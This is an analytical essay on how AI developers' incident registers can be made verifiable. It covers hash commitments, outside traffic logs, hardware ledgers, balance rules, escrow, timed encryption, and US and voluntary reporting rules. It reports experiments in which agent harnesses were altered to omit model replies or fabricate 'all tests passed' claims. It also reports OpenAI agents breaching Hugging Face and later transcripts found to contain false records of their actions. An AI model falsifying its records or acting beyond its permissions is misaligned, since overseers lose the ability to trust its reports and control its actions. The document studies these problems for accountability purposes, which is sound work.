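Even if the developer opened all twelve records, added witnesses and anchored the head every second, the checks would come out the same whether or not it had hidden an incident by never committing it. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance of a hidden incident before checking should therefore still think 20% afterwards.

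The proof depends mostly on its premise. If every email has to pass through a gateway that outsiders run, an extra email would change the gateway's log, and an auditor might be able to support a claim about emails. The proof also requires a sound rule to be right in every possible history, while readers usually accept a conclusion that is probably right. A developer whose software logs everything automatically is less likely to omit an incident than one whose staff write the entries by hand, because someone would have to interfere with the software. Readers who reason this way are relying on what they know about the logging software, and the hashes add nothing to that knowledge.

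### One outside record is enough to refute the claim

Refuting the claim takes much less evidence. Zhao proves that if the records show an action that needed permission, and a complete log of permissions has no entry for it, "contradicted" is correct in every history that fits those records. Suppose a hosting company's server logs show that the developer's agent broke in on 14 August, and the developer's register has no entry for the break-in. The claim is then false, and publishing more commitments can't make it true.

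The developer's existing commitments help the hosting company, because once the developer has anchored the final head and count, it cannot add an entry for August after the company complains. The developer could still claim that one of its unopened records covers the break-in, so the register should make the date of every incident public.

The hosting company still has to show that its logs are genuine, that the agent belonged to this developer, and that the event counts as an incident. Showing whose agent it was can be difficult, as it was for Hugging Face in July 2026.

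### The 28-fault test

Zhao cites an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, on the records of coding agents. A harness is the software that runs an agent. It passes messages between the model and its tools, and it usually writes the only record of what happened. Dai and colleagues took aider, a coding harness, and gave it a hash chain over its own record. They then tampered with the function that writes the model's replies:

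- In 14 runs, the harness left the model's first reply out of the record.
- In another 14, it added a sentence in which the model appeared to report that every test had passed. The model had written no such sentence.

A separate program outside the harness logged all the harness's traffic with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. Dai and colleagues compared this log with the harness's own record in both directions. A message found only in the outside log was an omission, and one found only in the harness's record was a fabrication. The hash chain verified on all 28 false records, but the comparison found all 28 faults and raised no alarm on 28 honest aider records.

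The hash chain was bound to fail, because it covers whatever the harness writes. The result for the outside log is more informative, but Dai and colleagues call this the easiest of their tests, since they knew in advance what was false. They used only one harness, and no run lasted more than seven minutes. Every fault also occurred in a run that the outside log monitored, whereas a developer that wanted to hide an incident might have run the agent somewhere else.

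The outside log also did well in a harder test. Dai and colleagues fixed their comparison rules, recorded a hash of the file containing them, and only then collected 84 new runs from three harnesses with another company's model. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, including 29 of 30 omissions, and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. Fixing the rules first was important because, on an earlier set, the comparison had flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, and only one after they added more.

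Reading a record carefully was a poor substitute for comparing it with a second log. Dai and colleagues asked two language models whether each aider record was a faithful account of its run. One model called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest records. The other called 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest records.

The most important finding for honest developers is that a harness can omit tool calls from its records even when nobody has tampered with it. In 28 runs of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records. If the model asked for several calls at once, or included an argument that SWE-agent did not accept, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. A developer that hashed and anchored these records immediately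 would have committed in good faith to incomplete transcripts.

Missing entries are hard to notice because there is seldom anything to compare a record with. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks, using one language model to read the source code and another to check the first model's verdicts. They found that none of the frameworks keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

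### Numbers that the publisher does not assign

Consecutive numbers help readers detect an unrecorded event only if something outside the publisher's control assigns them before the publisher can choose what to leave out. A publisher that numbers its own entries can leave out an event after entry 41 and give number 42 to the next event it is willing to record, so readers see no gap. Brömme proposes an audit gateway to assign the numbers, which works only for events that have to pass through it.

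Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, give the job to protected hardware. Their system, CORDE, is for AI services that process a user's data in a sealed part of a computer, where even the provider cannot read it. An agent may still need to send some of that data out, for example in a web search. CORDE makes it declare the data first:

1. The agent's software sends the exact data, the recipient and a reason to a ledger, which runs in separate protected hardware.
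2. The ledger gives this declaration the next number in the user's series, stores it and sends a confirmation.
3. Only then does the software send the data to the recipient.
4. When the user later asks for the records, the request includes a fresh random value. The ledger signs this value together with the latest number, say 57.
5. The user checks the signature on each record and makes sure that all the numbers from 1 to 57 are present.

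The fresh value stops the provider from replaying an old answer that ended at 40, which would be a form of truncation. Users check that the right software is running by comparing the hardware-signed digest to a published one.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters more than the numbers themselves. Because the software waits for the confirmation, nothing can leave without being declared as long as the hardware and software work as intended. Zhao's premise then no longer holds for disclosures, because any extra disclosure would add an entry to the ledger.

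In a trial with 723 tasks, the receiving servers logged 13,402 requests from agents, and each matched exactly one declaration. The declarations slowed the tasks by 0.44%. Shiina and colleagues ran both the agents and the servers, so the match is evidence that CORDE works in normal use, but not that it withstands a dishonest provider. They also deliberately made the ledger fail and confirmed that the agent then sent nothing.

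CORDE does not guarantee that the records remain available. The provider can delete or withhold them. The user then gets an error instead of a shortened list, but can't tell whether sabotage or a crash caused it. If too many of the ledger's machines fail at once, the ledger loses its keys, and users can no longer retrieve and verify the old records. Shiina and colleagues assume that a provider will avoid causing such errors because it would lose users' trust. That is plausible in everyday business, but a developer with a serious incident to hide might prefer an unexplained outage.

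Users also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and whoever reviewed the code. A provider could declare data in a disguised form that only it understands, and Shiina and colleagues assume that it won't. For incident records, the main limitation is that the ledger covers only data that leaves the protected system. If an agent disables a monitor inside that system, or the developer runs the model on ordinary machines, the ledger will have no numbered declaration of it.

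### Matching against somebody else's records

An auditor can also compare the publisher's records with those of a second party, such as a gateway. Zhao recommends checking that every entry in the gateway's log has a match in the agent's log, and vice versa. This can reveal omissions, but only of events the second party sees. A mail gateway, for example, records emails but would not record that an agent deleted a file.

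Even a second log in the right place can contain the same false result as the first. Dai and colleagues altered a harness to report failed tests as passed, both to the model and in its own record. The false result therefore also entered the external log of traffic with the model. The process log revealed the falsification in all 11 runs where it occurred, because it included the failed tests' exit codes.

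The second party also has to be independent of the publisher. Zhao treats a mail gateway as independent if another team in the same firm runs it, which makes sense when the auditor is checking one team. But when a company makes a public claim about its incidents, the whole company is being audited, so its IT department's logs are not independent.

Dai and colleagues found a better second party for their 84 runs in the company that supplied the model. It had kept its own copies of all 708 calls, and each copy matched the outside log byte for byte. A developer that tests its own model has no separate supplier, so it would be checking its logs against its own copies.

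Matching can also make a selective register look complete. Suppose 20 of a developer's 50 incidents left traces at other companies. The developer could register those 20, omit the other 30 and pass every comparison. The outside reports are not a random sample of the developer's incidents, since they cover only those that outsiders could see. An auditor who found a match for all 20 reports therefore could not conclude that the register was reliable.

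### Balance rules

A balance rule checks totals. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, proposes one for AI services that generate text or images. The document is an individual draft, and Kamimura founded VeritasChain, which promotes the same method as part of a framework called CAP-SRP, so it is best read as a vendor's proposal. The service has to log an attempt when a request arrives, before any safety check, and exactly one outcome afterwards. Once no requests are pending, the totals should balance:

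attempts = outputs + refusals + errors

Suppose a service logs 1,000 attempts, 940 outputs, 50 refusals and 10 errors. If it deletes five embarrassing outputs, the outcomes add up to only 995, and readers can see that something is missing. If it also deletes the five matching attempts, both totals are 995 and the counts no longer reveal the deletion. Kamimura acknowledges this and points out that readers also need a commitment to the whole set of entries, such as the one a transparency log provides. That commitment would expose entries deleted after it was made, but not requests that the service never logged.

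The rule also cannot detect a false label. The service could record a harmful image as a refusal and the totals would still balance, although the user who received the image could show that the entry was false.

In the October version, Kamimura withdrew the statement that logging attempts first "prevents" selective logging. He now claims only that readers can see when a logged attempt has no outcome. VeritasChain concedes in its press release that CAP-SRP cannot prove the absence of unlogged outputs, although the headline calls it a "Verifiable Non-Generation Framework".

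A developer could adapt the rule to incidents:

alarms = incidents + dismissed alarms + open cases

This would be useful if the monitoring software sent each alarm to an outside log before any employee saw it. The developer then could not omit an alarm without making the total wrong, but it could still dismiss one.

### Deciding what counts as an incident

Even a complete log of everything a developer's agents did would not settle whether the developer's list of incidents is complete. The log might have millions of entries, and somebody would have to decide which were incidents. A register of incidents contains only the events that staff put there. If they decide an alarm was harmless, the register contains neither the alarm nor the decision.

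Staff can make such decisions in good faith and still be wrong. OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym test continue on 27 June, and a register of confirmed incidents would probably have had no entry for that day.

Cryptography can't make this judgement. Brömme notes that a system for preserving evidence does not determine whether an incident is reportable. Zhao places a similar limit on policies that depend on meaning, such as a rule that an agent must disclose no identifying information. But a developer can make its classification open to checking:

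1. It publishes its definition of an incident, with a version number, before the year begins. Otherwise, it could narrow the definition in November to exclude something that happened in June.
2. It commits to every alarm, including those it dismisses, together with the decision, the reason and the person responsible.
3. An outside reviewer draws dismissed alarms at random and applies the published definition to them.

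If the reviewer read 300 of 5,000 dismissed alarms and found three that met the definition, the best estimate would be 50 in total, with a plausible range of about 10 to 145. Even one such alarm would show that the register was incomplete. The developer should also log every change to its alarm settings, because raising a threshold could remove thousands of alarms without anyone dismissing them.

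A developer could also make a narrower claim that an auditor can check, such as "From 1 January to 31 December, we registered every connection in company X's gateway log that meets version 3 of our incident definition." This specifies the policy, the period, the record and who writes it. Readers can tell from the wording that the claim does not cover an agent that deceives staff without connecting to anything, whereas "all our incidents" suggests that nothing is missing.

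## Making a publisher open: deadlines, escrow and timed encryption

Suppose a developer anchors a salted commitment to an incident record in October and promises to open it in March, but March passes without a release. Because of the commitment, readers can tell which record is missing, but they cannot use the hash to recover the record or find out why it is late. This failure is called refusal to open, and checks on hashes, signatures or anchors cannot prevent it.

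The developer may say that it has lost the salt. It could still publish the record, but nobody could verify the text without searching 2²⁵⁶ possible salts. Readers cannot tell an accidental loss from a deliberate one, so a developer could delete the salt to hide the record and release a milder text instead. It is therefore sensible to treat an unverifiable release as no release. This is harsh on a developer that really has lost its salt, but keeping several copies of 32 bytes is easy.

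### When silence is informative

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why staying silent can fail to hide bad news. They considered a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it. In a version of the argument for incident records, readers know that each of many developers holds one record. Each record has a score from 0 (very damaging to the developer) to 1 (harmless), and all scores are equally likely.

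If every developer stayed silent, readers would assume the average score, 0.5. Developers with higher scores would gain by opening their records. Readers would then know that the remaining scores were below 0.5 and assume 0.25, so developers with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 would open their records too. The next estimate would be 0.125, and this process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only a developer with the worst possible record had nothing to gain by opening it.

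Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops early if readers are unsure whether the silent party has anything to disclose. Let v be the record's score, uniform from 0 to 1, and let p be the probability that the developer holds a record. A developer without a record must stay silent and cannot prove that it has nothing, while one with a record withholds it if v is below some threshold t.

Readers who see silence have to average over both possibilities. With probability 1 − p there is no record, and their best guess stays at 1/2. With probability p·t there is a record that scores below t, and the average of those is t/2. Their estimate is therefore:

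[(1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·t]

A developer whose record scores exactly t does equally well by opening it or staying silent, so this estimate must equal t. Rearranging gives:

p·t²/2 + (1 − p)·t − (1 − p)/2 = 0

The solution is t = s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − p). Because scores are uniform, t is also the share of existing records that stay hidden.

| Probability p of holding a record | Threshold t | Silent developers that hold a record |
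|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | None stay silent, except at a score of exactly 0 |

The model probably understates the problem for incidents, because a developer without a record counts as average in it. If no record means no incident, readers might give that developer a score of 1. The thresholds then rise to 0.73 at p = 0.5 and 0.37 at p = 0.9, because a developer that withholds its record looks the same as one that had no incidents that year.

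A commitment that proves a record exists raises p to 1, so unravelling works again. An anchored count of entries has the same effect. Opaque values published at fixed intervals do not, because outsiders can't tell whether there is anything to open.

A bare hash does not prove that a record exists, since it could be 32 random bytes. The developer has to sign a statement that the hash commits to a record of a particular incident, and readers have to believe that it would not sign a false one. The model also depends on whether the developer *can* open the record. If readers think that one developer in a hundred honestly loses its salt, p is 0.99 and the worst 9% of records stay closed. Ninety percent of the developers that claimed a loss would then be hiding something, but readers could not tell which ones.

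The argument also assumes that opening a record harms the developer only through the bad news it reveals, that everyone agrees on which records are bad, and that readers know nothing innocent explains the silence. The last assumption often fails for incident records, because a flaw may still be unpatched, a court may have forbidden publication, or the record may contain a customer's data. Finally, readers have to infer from silence that the news is bad. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes laboratory experiments in which people were not suspicious enough of silence, and senders with bad news took advantage of this.

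A public deadline makes it easier to assess innocent explanations for a developer's silence. Silence means little before the date, when every developer would be silent, but a developer that stays silent afterwards has to give a reason. Anthropic promised to open its April hashes within 135 days without a public starting date, so outsiders could not tell whether the deadline for any particular hash had passed. A developer could also list acceptable reasons for delay in advance and name someone outside the company to confirm them. For example, a software vendor can confirm that a flaw is still unpatched.

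But pressure to open a commitment also gives a developer a reason not to make one. A developer that reads a record first can avoid the pressure by not committing to it. The argument works best for records that the developer commits to routinely, before it knows what they will show.

### Escrow

A developer can also give up the choice of whether to open the commitment by depositing the record and salt with an escrow holder, who has instructions to publish them on a set date. At the deposit, the holder should check that H(salt ‖ record) matches the public commitment, since otherwise the developer could hand over a file of nonsense. The holder should then sign a public receipt with the commitment and the release date, so that readers know whom to ask.

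A single holder might leak the record, lose it, go bankrupt or give in to the developer that pays its fees. Adi Shamir's secret sharing, published in 1979, spreads these risks. The developer encrypts the record and salt with a random key and gives everyone a copy of the encrypted file. It then splits the key among five holders so that any three can rebuild it. The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola and two do not. Here is a toy example, in which every result is the remainder after division by 101:

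1. The key is 42. The developer picks two random numbers, 17 and 5, and forms f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x².
2. It gives the five holders the values f(1) to f(5), which are 64, 96, 37, 89 and 50.
3. On the release date, holders 1, 2 and 3 compute 3 × 64 − 3 × 96 + 37 = −59. Adding 101 gives 42, the key.

Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers. Two holders learn nothing about the key, because exactly one curve of this form passes through their two points and each possible key from 0 to 100. A real scheme uses a 256-bit key and a much larger prime in place of 101.

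Three dishonest holders can open the record early, and three who lose their shares or refuse to cooperate can keep it closed forever. The threshold determines which of these is more likely. Suppose each holder independently has a 10% chance of joining an early leak and a 10% chance of failing on the release date:

| Shares needed | Record leaks early | Record cannot be opened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
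| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |

Real holders are unlikely to be this independent. Five law firms that all want the developer's business might fail together, and one court might be able to give orders to all five. A regulator, an insurer, a university, a newspaper and an organisation abroad would be a better mix. The developer should choose at most two of the holders, because three who favoured it could block the release.

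The developer could also hand out shares that do not lie on one curve, in which case the holders would rebuild a useless key. In 1987 Paul Feldman published a way for each holder to check its share against public values without learning the key. Even if the key works, the developer might have encrypted a different file from the one it committed to, so somebody still has to check the decrypted file against the commitment.

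The holders also need instructions they can follow without consulting the developer. One proposal for AI model releases would put a copy of each deployed model in escrow, with a schedule for its release set in advance. The copy might become public once publicly available models exceeded it on every risk the developer tracks, and anyone could then check it against the hash published with the original release. Such a condition adapts to events, but someone has to decide when it has been met. For an incident record, the instruction could be to publish 30 days after the vendor's patch, and no later than a fixed date. The fixed date limits how long a dispute about the patch could delay publication.

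### Timed encryption

Timed encryption needs no escrow holders. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed one method in *Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto* (1996). The developer encrypts the record with a key that anyone can recover by doing a long calculation, and sets the length of the calculation to match the delay it wants.

The calculation squares a number over and over, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. The final number hides the record's key. Each squaring needs the previous result, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. Take the primes 11 and 23, which give n = 253. Starting from 2, ten squarings produce 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. The developer knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings amount to raising 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The developer divides 1,024 by (11 −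 1) × (23 − 1) = 220, keeps the remainder, 144, and computes 2¹⁴⁴ modulo 253, which is also 71. For ten trillion squarings, the shortcut replaces months of work with a fraction of a second.

It is hard to predict how long a puzzle will last. In 1999 Rivest set one that required almost 80 trillion squarings and expected it to take about 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary processor. Another team with specialised hardware expected to need only about two months. At that ratio, a record meant to stay closed for one year on ordinary hardware could be opened in less than three weeks on specialised hardware. The record might also never open, because the calculation starts only when someone decides to run it, and nobody may bother if the incident looks dull.

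drand, a public randomness network run jointly by companies, universities and other organisations, gives a much more precise date. Its main network for this purpose publishes a new value every three seconds, and each value is a joint signature on the number of the current round. The cryptography allows anyone to encrypt a file so that a future signature will decrypt it:

1. The developer works out which round will take place at the release time. A year from now is about 10.5 million rounds away.
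2. It encrypts the record and salt using the network's public key and that round number.
3. It publishes the encrypted file, and other people make copies.
4. When the round arrives, the network signs the round number as usual, and anyone can use the signature to decrypt the file.

The developer takes no part in the last step and cannot prevent it. The network's members do not need to know that the file exists. Readers and the developer must trust that not enough members will collude to sign future rounds early, and that enough of them will keep the network running. If the network shut down in 2029, a record locked until 2030 would stay locked unless the members released their keys.

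With timed encryption, nobody can stop a release that has become dangerous, either. Suppose the record describes an exploit, and the developer chooses 1 April because the vendor expects to release a patch in January. If the patch still isn't out by 1 April, the exploit becomes public anyway, whereas escrow holders could have delayed the release. A developer could reasonably use timed encryption for the timeline and the staff's notes, and escrow for exploits and personal data, provided it committed to those parts separately.

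A developer could commit to a frank report but encrypt a blank page, which the network would then open on schedule. Readers would see that the page did not match the commitment, but they still would not have the report. The developer could rule this out in advance with a zero-knowledge proof that the file contains a salt and record whose hash is the commitment. Such a proof would probably be slow to produce for a long transcript, since even one short update took Perry and Zhukov's prototype more than half an hour.

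An auditor could do the check with less work. The developer would show the auditor the record, the salt and the random values used for encryption. The auditor would recompute the commitment and the encrypted file, then sign a statement that they match what the developer published. Having seen the record, the auditor could leak it, but could not delay its release.

Timed encryption has an advantage over a promise, even without a proof or an auditor. If the developer signs a statement that the file contains the committed record, and the file turns out to contain something else, anyone can show that the statement was false. The developer cannot blame a lost salt, because the salt was supposed to be in the file.

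### What reporting laws require

Reporting laws can compel a developer to hand over an account of an incident whether or not it has committed to one. Three US states have passed such laws for developers of frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's reporting rules, which Counsel Stack reproduces, are part of SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) are largely similar.

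| State | Report due | If death or serious injury is imminent | First public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| New York | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 24 hours | 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois | 72 hours after it has facts to support a reasonable belief | 24 hours | 1 January 2029 |

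New York's reporting duty takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those limits were $10 million and $30 million before the state amended the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* puts California's limit at $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer that expected to lose a large contract over a record might well withhold it and risk the fine.

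The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires more of companies that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, they must make a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must cover the chain of events and the root cause, and companies must keep the documentation for at least five years. Signing is voluntary, and the code itself sets no fines. Under the AI Act, which the code helps companies comply with, providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

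The three states' reporting provisions don't require a hash or any other commitment, and the institute's summary of the code doesn't mention one. The state laws require little in a report beyond the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer may amend the report later.

An early report does anchor the few sentences in it, because the agency has a copy that the developer cannot change. But all three states exempt these reports from their public-records laws, and the annual summaries are anonymous and aggregated, so readers cannot compare the first account with the one the developer eventually publishes.

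A state could fix much of this by adding one field to the reporting form for a salted hash of the records behind the report. The agency could publish the hash at once, which would reveal that an incident had occurred but nothing about its content. New York might be able to do this without a new law, since *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

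New York and Illinois already require a developer that redacts a safety framework or transparency report to describe and justify the redaction and keep the original text for five years. A published hash of the original would let an auditor check years later that the developer had kept the same text.

### Whether the July breach was reportable

These duties apply only to a "critical safety incident", which the three laws define in the same terms. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face may not have been one. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury or damage of more than a billion dollars. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside an evaluation designed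 to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the breach arguably met the condition about evaluations, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and was not trying to elicit an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, since nobody outside OpenAI knew in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They considered the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

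Since they wrote, Wijk and colleagues have found false records of actions in some of the agents' transcripts, which strengthens the evidence of deception. This makes the deception condition easier to satisfy, but it does little to settle whether the catastrophic risk condition is met.

Arnold and Llerena object more generally that a developer often cannot tell whether an event meets these conditions until it has investigated, yet a report is meant to prompt that investigation. They suggest that a law could require only a simple notice at first and a full report after the developer has dealt with the incident. The notice would be a natural place for a commitment, which would lock in the early evidence while the developer was still working out what it meant.

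Even if the breach was reportable, a report to California would have added little to what readers know. The state's 15-day deadline, counted from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, fell on 4 August. OpenAI's public admission of 21 July probably contained more than the state's form requires.

### The SAFE draft

On 4 August a group of technology companies proposed a broader but voluntary arrangement, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the companies that drafted the proposal. They belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 members. The proposal was a request for comments rather than a finished standard.

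Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the main duties of members, who would have to report any incident in which an AI system accessed another party's system without authorisation, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also have to report some near misses. A developer could not use its agent's belief that the target was a simulation as an excuse. If OpenAI had been a member, it would clearly have had to report the July breach.

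The draft sets these deadlines:

- **As soon as possible**: notify affected organisations.
- **Four business days**: send SAFE a confidential report.
- **30 days**: publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate.
- **90 days**: provide an update on what the member has fixed.

If the periods had run from 20 July, OpenAI's confidential report would have been due on 24 July, its public one on 19 August and its update on 18 October. Only the 30-day limit requires publication, and it has a wide exception. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the draft as making publication "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A developer with a damaging record could probably find such a constraint and cite it as an innocent reason for not publishing.

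Members would have to preserve prompts, agent traces, tool calls, permissions and credentials. This is close to the evidence that investigators wanted after the July breach, but neither Axios nor Cybersecurity Dive describes any duty to make a cryptographic commitment to it. If the confidential report had to include a hash and a count of the preserved files, SAFE would have both within four business days and could later check the files against them. It could publish the hash even if the member kept the records private for a year.

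Dai and colleagues found that current harnesses can leave tool calls out of their records, so Justin Boitano of Nvidia was too generous when he told Axios that he thinks of the harness as an agent's flight recorder. SAFE would do better to ask for traffic logs from outside the harness as well.

SAFE is modelled on the confidential system that NASA runs for reports of aviation safety problems. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, attribute much of that system's success to NASA not regulating airlines. NASA can promise people who report problems anonymity and some protection from liability. SAFE would be independent of any single vendor, but it has no formal safe harbour, so a member's frank report could still hurt that member in court. The alliance is relying on security companies' existing habit of sharing information. It is unclear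 whether that habit extends to the largest AI developers, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance when the draft appeared.

Wei and Heim also warn that one system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the prospect of fines discourages people from reporting voluntarily. Similarly, if a regulator fined developers for failing to open a commitment but not for failing to make one, developers would have an incentive to commit to fewer records. The penalty for leaving out a reportable incident therefore has to be at least as high as the penalty for refusing to open its record.
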